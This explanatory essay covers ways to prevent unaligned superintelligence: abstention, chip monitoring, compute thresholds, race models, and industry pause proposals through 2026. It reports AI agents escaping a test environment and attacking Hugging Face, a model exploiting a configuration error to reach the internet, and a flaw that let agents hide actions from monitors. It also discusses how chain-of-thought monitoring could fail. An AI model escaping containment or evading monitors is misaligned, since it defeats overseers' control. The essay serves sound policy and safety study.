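# Preventing Unaligned Superintelligence Without Building an Aligned One: Abstention, Monitoring, Enforcement and Their Risks

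## What does it mean to prevent a dangerous AI instead of aligning it?

A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No laboratory has announced one yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and reports that AI researchers now anticipate its arrival. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older and weaker notion: an AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. Most authors before about 2020 wrote about AGI and thought superintelligence could follow it quickly.

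An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend, and unaligned if it does not. Older texts use the term "friendly AI" for an aligned superintelligence. Most AI safety research is about how to build one. The alternative is suppression, which means any measure that keeps an unaligned superintelligence from existing or acting without making it aligned. Developers can decline to build such a system, states can monitor chips and research or confiscate and disable computing equipment, and operators can try to shut down a running system. Relinquishment is a narrower term that means deliberately giving up a technology, by choice or by law. Policing means detecting and stopping those who develop a forbidden AI, by force of law or arms if needed.

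An unaligned AI could be dangerous without being malicious. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises the field's reasoning at the time. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system that has been switched off achieves nothing. A capable system will therefore tend to acquire resources, copy itself and protect its own operation, whatever its goal, unless its design prevents this. Choosing a good goal is also hard, because nobody has written down human values in a form that a machine could safely maximise. For example, a machine with the goal of satisfying people's preferences might alter their brains to make their preferences very easy to satisfy.

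A dangerous AI would not have to be a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI of roughly human ability could make many copies of itself, coordinate them better than people coordinate, and think faster than any person. This complicates suppression, since a ban may have to cover systems well below superintelligence.

Plenty of people have rejected the whole line of thought. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers can at best speed up the experimental work of testing theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that ignoring the risk requires confidence that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that early work on the problem can achieve very little, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. The first of these beliefs was common when they wrote but is much harder to hold in 2026.

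Those who accept the risk and still look beyond alignment do so mainly because of timing. No developer has a method that reliably aligns a very capable AI, so developers also rely on oversight: they audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. One of the more useful tools is a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer, for signs of an intent to misbehave. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this monitoring shows promise but may be fragile, and that it misses some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) then drew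 on 25 expert interviews to map the ways in which oversight could degrade. For example, if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, a monitor would have less to read. The institute argues that as AI systems take on longer and more autonomous tasks, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust them. Alignment may still succeed, but a developer who built a superintelligence in the next few years would be relying on oversight that misses some misbehaviour.

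### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Making one takes chips, algorithms, data and people, and every form of suppression acts on one of these or on the finished model.

The chips come from semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, which cost billions of dollars each. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) puts the number of fabs in the world at around 200. Only a handful can produce the most advanced AI chips. A developer buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, houses them in data centres with large supplies of power and cooling, and connects them to work on one job. The computing power that trains or runs an AI is called compute. Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of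 a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The algorithms define a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers (the weights) and rules for turning an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. During training, the software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further on worked examples, human ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

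Training creates or improves a model, whereas inference runs a finished one. A large training run uses many connected chips for weeks. Inference can be split into small jobs that run in different places, although serving millions of users takes enormous compute in total. The boundary has blurred because, in the later stage of training, a model produces huge numbers of answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. The most important difference for suppression is that a finished model's weights are a file that can be copied, and anyone who obtains it can run the model without repeating the training.

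Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on a computer. The time a run takes follows from a simple formula:

T = F / (N × r × u)

Here F is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of one chip, and u the fraction of that speed which the run achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. On 1,000 chips the same run would take roughly eight years. This difference is the main reason people think a ban could work, because a violator who wants to finish quickly needs a very large installation, which is expensive and hard to hide. The main threat to a ban is algorithmic progress, which shrinks F by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. If F falls tenfold, 10,000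 chips can finish the run in the same 29 days.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability after first breaking the rules. Inspectors need to find the violation, and governments need to respond, before that time runs out.

Turchin and colleagues look for a scarce "commodity" needed for AI that a global authority could restrict, and list supercomputers, programmers, knowledge about AI, fabs, internet access and electricity. They consider fabs the rarest of these. Closing every fab would stop the supply of new computers, but the world may already have enough chips to create a dangerous AI, especially given the large stock of graphics cards. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related danger, the hardware overhang. If chips pile up while software lags, there will be enough hardware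 to run thousands or millions of copies when somebody finds the right software. A ban on training that left chip production alone would build up such a stock.

### How earlier writers sorted the options

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) classifies strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Unanimous strategies need everyone, so a single defector or a small group can ruin them. Majority strategies need most members of a group, such as a legislature or the United Nations. Local strategies need only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky regards unanimous strategies as unworkable, though people keep proposing them, and majority strategies as sometimes workable after decades of effort. He thinks local strategies are usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million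 dollars is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the world.

Under this scheme, halting a technology altogether is a unanimous strategy and therefore hopeless, while slowing one down is a difficult majority strategy. Yudkowsky concluded that the best strategy was local, meaning that some group had to build the first powerful AI and make it friendly at the first attempt. Opinion has since shifted, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted an international agreement to ban superintelligence.

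The 2008 verdict depends on how many parties could build a dangerous AI. If any competent team with rented servers could do it, a ban would need everyone's consent. If it takes 100,000 advanced chips, few parties could defect, and a coalition that controls the chip supply can coerce those who refuse. Enforcement therefore lets a ban work with a strong majority instead of unanimous consent, as long as the inputs stay scarce.

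Sotala and Yampolskiy divide proposals into societal measures, external constraints and internal constraints. Societal measures change what people and institutions do. They range from doing nothing, through integrating AGIs into society and regulating research, to merging humans with machines and relinquishing AGI altogether, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in 2000. External constraints limit what a system can do, for instance by confining it. Internal constraints, which include alignment, shape the system's own goals. Regulation and relinquishment overlap in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. One proposal would have review boards examine AGI research, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. Another, which they call possibly the most detailed so far, is a treaty under which a body of experts decides whether a line of research gives a "reasonable level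 of concern". If it does, states must regulate or temporarily prohibit it. The approaches they find most promising include regulation but not relinquishment.

Turchin and colleagues distinguish local solutions, such as aligning or confining a particular system, from global solutions, which affect every AI that anyone might build. They divide global solutions into four groups: no AI, where a ban or some other obstacle prevents it; one AI, where the first superintelligence prevents any others; a net of many AIs that hold each other in check and act as police; and humans who augment themselves or become part of the AI. Nearly everything that counts as suppression falls under "no AI", which ranges from legal bans to war and includes slower obstacles such as overregulation and a loss of public interest in the field.

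None of these authors sorted exactly the options that matter most today, so the placing in the table is a matter of interpretation.

| Option | Whose cooperation it needs | Where it acts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers abstain | Everyone able to build | Society (relinquishment) | Global, if all take part |
| States monitor chips and research | A majority strong enough to cover the chip supply | Society (regulation) | Global |
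| States confiscate or disable compute | A majority, or one very powerful state | Society (regulation with force behind it) | Global, or local if it stops at a border |
| Operators shut down a running system | Those who control its hardware | Outside the system | Local |
| AI police | The owners of one dominant AI, or of several | Inside the police AI, whose goals must be sound | Global |

AI police, or AI systems that detect and stop the creation of dangerous ones, fit badly in any scheme of suppression because their makers must first solve part of alignment. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that once AGIs are already at work, humans and narrow AIs could not enforce the rules for long, so enforcement would require AGIs that conform to human values. Yudkowsky adds that AIs that keep themselves below a fixed level of ability contribute nothing unless they can defeat uncapped AIs or prevent their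 creation.

### Coverage, duration and exit

These classifications also suggest that any option must cover every actor able to build a dangerous system, last long enough, and have a way to end.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, a point they say is frequently forgotten. A proposal also needs a mechanism that makes nearly all AGIs safe or unable to do considerable harm. Abstention needs the same coverage, because a laboratory that stops does not prevent others from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up if nobody can stop the dealing. Turchin and colleagues doubted in 2019 that a legal ban could ever cover everyone without a powerful global government, and thought that only a spectacular accident could win support for one. Frontier training has since concentrated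 in a few very large data centres, which makes coverage easier for now but does not help with secret state projects or copies of weights that have already spread.

Duration is harder to assess because nobody knows how long alignment will take, but some measures would be too short-lived on any reasonable guess. Turchin and colleagues consider the extreme case of nuclear detonations at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulses could destroy unshielded electronics around the world. Industry would stop and mass starvation could follow, but a civilisation that recovered could build AI again. They also note that the global recession of 2008 had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development.

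Even when a ban is well run, the risk that it fails accumulates over time. If it fails with the same probability p each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, the ban has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. With p at 0.5%, the fifty-year figure rises to 78%. But p probably increases over time, because cheaper chips and better algorithms make violations easier each year. Yudkowsky made this point half in jest with a Moore's law of mad science, under which the intelligence needed to destroy the world drops by one IQ point every eighteen months.

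The need for an exit is the least obvious of the three demands. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that humanity could go on indefinitely without a smarter mind appearing. If he is right, suppression can only delay its arrival, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one use for it, differential progress, in which safety work outpaces capability work so that developers can build a safe superhuman AI before anyone builds an arbitrary one.

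The opposite danger is that a ban never ends even though it could. Turchin and colleagues rank outcomes on five levels, from the survival of a single human being to a future better than anyone can now describe. They consider a world without advanced AI acceptable, but place it only in the middle. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that anything short of the full realisation of human potential is an existential catastrophe, and by that standard a permanent ban would be one. When a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time, it is called lock-in, and this can happen to both the ban and the regime that enforces it.

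Ending a ban on superintelligence at the right time takes more than a clause in a treaty. Someone must be able to recognise that alignment has been solved, which is itself an unsolved technical problem, and must have the authority and motive to lift the ban. A treaty that expires after ten years may well end too soon. If a treaty has no fixed term, officials whose power depends on keeping it in force may decide when it ends.

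## Can developers simply agree not to build it?

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) and robots more intelligent than people. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, so only states have built one. Joy expected the newer technologies to need little more than knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single release could keep spreading. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, including limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

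Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, and an international convention banned them in 1972. Joy thought the work already done on verifying such treaties could be extended to commercial technology. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. But the precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for nearly twenty years.

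The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had set off Joy's worries, gave his fullest reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that giving up whole fields would mean losing cures for diseases, and that only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce it. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would continue it while responsible scientists lacked the tools to defend against them. He saw no single step to forbid, because these technologies grow out of thousands of small advances, each with an ordinary commercial reason. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up a specific dangerous thing, such as a nanomachine that can copy itself in the natural environment, and keep the rest of the field.

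Kurzweil's point about small advances is somewhat weaker now, because the most capable AI comes from a few enormous training runs. A ban on superintelligence alone would be fairly narrow in his sense, since people could keep the AI they have. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, called for such a ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A narrow ban is easier to accept, but everyone able to build superintelligence would still have to accept it.

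### Why each team cuts corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure on developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which determines the outcome for all of them. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

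Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *e* × *s*. The price is a loss of *d* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ / (n × e)

with *s* capped at 1. Take *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. Two teams both choose full safety, and there is no disaster. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Each additional rival makes it less likely that a careful team wins, so care is worth less to it. Enmity works in the same direction: if the five teams cut theirs to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

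Disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/*n*, so the weaker teams take the fewest precautions and even the strongest does not take full precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead over the second team, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

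| What the teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The effect of adding a team depends on the assumptions. If enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability, another team can slightly reduce the danger, because the most capable team in a larger group has more capability to trade for safety.

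Among other simplifications, the model assumes a single winner, treats safety as one variable, and doesn't let teams stay out of the race. Still, it allows a rough estimate of what one team's abstention would achieve. If one of the five teams withdraws, the remaining four choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the race continues. Teams in the model also can't observe how careful the others are. Knowing a rival's capability encourages a team to cut corners, but being able to check the rival's precautions would let it promise restraint on condition that the rival does the same.

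### Why one defector is enough

An agreement to abstain can fail even if nobody wants to win a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, and everyone judges honestly but imperfectly whether it is a good idea. The step happens as soon as the most optimistic member takes it. The larger the group, the more likely its most optimistic member is badly wrong.

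For example, suppose building a certain system would do net harm of 1 unit, and each laboratory estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which happens 16% of the time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance would be about 1%. This is why Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group defer to a collective judgement, for instance by discussing the evidence or voting. However, deference protects the group only if everyone able to act takes part.

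The same arithmetic applies to broken promises. If 20 independent actors each have a 5% chance of defecting from an agreement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each has a 1% chance of defecting every year, the chance of at least one defection in ten years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To bring that below 10%, each actor's annual chance would have to be about 0.05%. Dividing the number of actors by four helps about as much as dividing each one's annual chance of defecting by four. The ten-year figure is about 39% with five actors at 1% a year or twenty at 0.25%.

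In practice, actors' choices are correlated, which can raise or lower the chance that at least one defects. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis, such as news that a rival country is close to superintelligence, in which each of the 20 actors defects with probability one half, and that nobody defects otherwise. Each actor's overall chance of defecting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one defection is 10%, rather than the 64% it would be if they chose independently. If a crisis does occur, about ten actors defect together. But if the others' restraint always leads exactly one actor to defect, a defection is certain, even though each actor's chance can still be 5%. Competition probably produces some of both effects. AI companies face the same investors and rivals, so their resolve tends to weaken at the same time, but each one's restraint also makes the market more attractive to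 the rest. The first defection also gives the others much less reason to keep their word.

These figures describe how often an agreement based on promises alone would break. A break would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because the defector would still have to obtain the chips, train the system and avoid being stopped.

### Moratoria among scientists

Scientists have tried voluntary restraint several times. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues abroad to withhold results on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because he feared Germany would build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the American groups then stopped delaying their own papers. Within days of the French group's April paper, German scientists alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives.

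The recombinant DNA moratorium went much better. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other molecular biologists, some of whom had pioneered methods for splicing genes from one organism into another, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. By Berg's account, researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to occur.

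This was easier than a halt on AI would be, because only a small community could do the work, the moratorium lasted only months, funders could punish anyone who ignored the guidelines that followed, and there was hardly any industry yet. The guidelines came under strain once scientists had a prize to compete for. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a rival laboratory to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The team destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

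Restraint on editing the human germline (changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations inherit) lasted less than three years. In December 2015, the organising committee of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create children this way before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his field condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

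The He case closely fits the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of scientists could have done what he did, nearly all of them thought it wrong, and he trusted his own judgement enough to proceed. The prison sentence may deter others, but it came after the births. Frontier AI has far fewer potential defectors, because few organisations can pay for the training, but those few have much more to gain.

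### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but few heads of AI companies did besides Elon Musk. No major developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched a new AI company in July. TIME reported that in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't commit them to any specific action.

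Anthropic went further in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and four months later it argued instead for the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause. According to a Reuters report in The Irish Times (2026), several well-resourced laboratories would have to agree to this, and they would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would be easier to carry out but would mainly change who leads, and that a poorly coordinated slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going.

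This reasoning matches the race model, in which one team's withdrawal reduced the danger only from 60% to 50%. It also shows how weak a company's own promise is, since Anthropic wrote the original commitment, decided when it no longer made sense, and removed it. Anthropic had a serious argument for doing so, but any other company in the same position could make the same argument.

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The background was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for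 sharing AI models. According to outside experts cited in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the laboratories turned to the government because no company can credibly slow down alone. Each would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and only a neutral party could check that all were slowing.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and a count of who signed. On the evening of 28 July, the signers included 546 people from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (1.9%). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. Five days later, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported a total of 1,324 signers.

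Support was broad partly because the signers asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. They disagreed about what those means were for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signer at OpenAI opposed stopping and hoped for many coexisting superintelligences. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too mild. He saw no use in preparing better security measures and oversight, because he does not expect either to contain a machine that improves itself.

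### OpenAI stops some of its training

In August 2026 OpenAI, a leading company, slowed down alone. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, the company's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Those rules required stronger safeguards before development could continue, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

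OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

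These pauses show that a company can stop under competitive pressure when it has a specific fault to fix, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for years. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI began releasing Astra within weeks of the first. Outsiders could also confirm little of what happened during the pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

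Even before the second pause, Pachocki said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across the industry.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. Companies give outside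 evaluators access like that of employees, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei's "pacing" does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he named no evidence that would change its mind. So the most prominent advocate of restraint among the developers rejects relinquishment, at least for now.

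*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting shortly before the essay. He now agreed with Amodei and promised the same access for evaluators. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express) says that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman, too, said that pacing did not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety measures use resources. For example, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models' reasoning takes 20% more computing power.

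Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express, he argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed an AI agent, Muse, over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. His argument works for faults that would drive customers away, but less well for a disaster that would hurt everyone, as the race model shows. Its teams suffer the full harm of a disaster themselves and still cut corners, because a team that takes every precaution expects to lose to one that does not.

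Whether a voluntary agreement could hold depends on what the companies prefer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. If that is right, an agreement without penalties would fail. But if each company would rather slow down together than race, and races only because it fears that the others will, it mainly needs assurance that they are slowing too. Outside evaluators could provide much of that assurance. Amodei and Altman talk as though they would prefer to slow down together, but the financial incentives suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Axios puts the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei wrote.

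Critics also doubted that companies should be the ones to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should police itself. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be setting limits for everyone. In the same article, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution adds that independent auditors remain under company control until the companies fix and publish their commitments. A limit on progress protects whoever is ahead. That does not make the danger less real, but it gives smaller rivals a reason to stay outside an agreement among the leaders that will eventually need them.

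Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's general strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, thinks the safer practices don't justify the speedup, since competitors copy the speed along with the precautions.

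### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is the essay and the public statements of support that the other executives made the same day. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement, but do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

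That distinction follows American law, which forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade but lets each firm set its own pace. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives endorsing the same idea in public may not amount to one. If they proved it, safety would be a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. Companies that agree to train smaller models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Agreements on testing methods or incident reporting are easier to defend because they leave each company free to compete on capability.

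Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Both can be right, since evaluators and safety standards may need no waiver while a joint limit on capabilities probably does. The law therefore leaves companies most free to slow down one at a time, which the race model suggests will help least. They can also lobby together for a compulsory limit, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, and it would also bind companies that had never agreed to anything.

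## What exactly would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

A law has to name an act that a court or an inspector can recognise, and "developing superintelligence" is hard to recognise. A company might break such a ban when it starts a training run, when the model passes some test, or when it deploys the model, and these moments can be months apart. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), does not specify which of these would count. The word is also losing its meaning in American law. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump announced in September 2026 that government documents would call all AI "super intelligence".

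A ban could define the forbidden system by what it could do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI would curb systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities. This definition captures what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

### Why drafters aim at the precursors

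Developers cannot tell from a plan what a model will be able to do. They have to train and test it, and they sometimes discover important abilities months later. If a ban covered only the finished system, proof of a violation would therefore come after the system existed. If that system were superintelligent and unaligned, the police would have to seize something that could hide its abilities and copy itself. A ban that applied only at release would take effect even later, and a model can do harm before then. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

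*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from text. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to control inference. That is much harder, because they would be looking for copies of a file instead of a few enormous data centres.

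Nuclear law handles a similar problem by controlling materials. Inspectors track enriched uranium and plutonium before anyone has built a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly what a first bomb would take. Compute is the obvious counterpart for AI, though no one can estimate the FLOP needed for a superintelligence nearly as precisely as physicists can calculate the uranium needed for a bomb.

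The line also has to be drawn well short of superintelligence because the final advances could come quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that AIs able to do AI research by themselves might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They therefore want to stop progress before AIs can do this research, which means forbidding systems that are clearly not superintelligent.

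### Limits on the size of training runs

A draft agreement written at MIRI would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could legally train either again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

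A limit this low would affect far more than the leading companies. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed finishes a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.4 million, which plenty of start-ups and some university groups could afford. People could still use today's AI, since the prohibition covers new training and the drafters want to preserve safe current applications.

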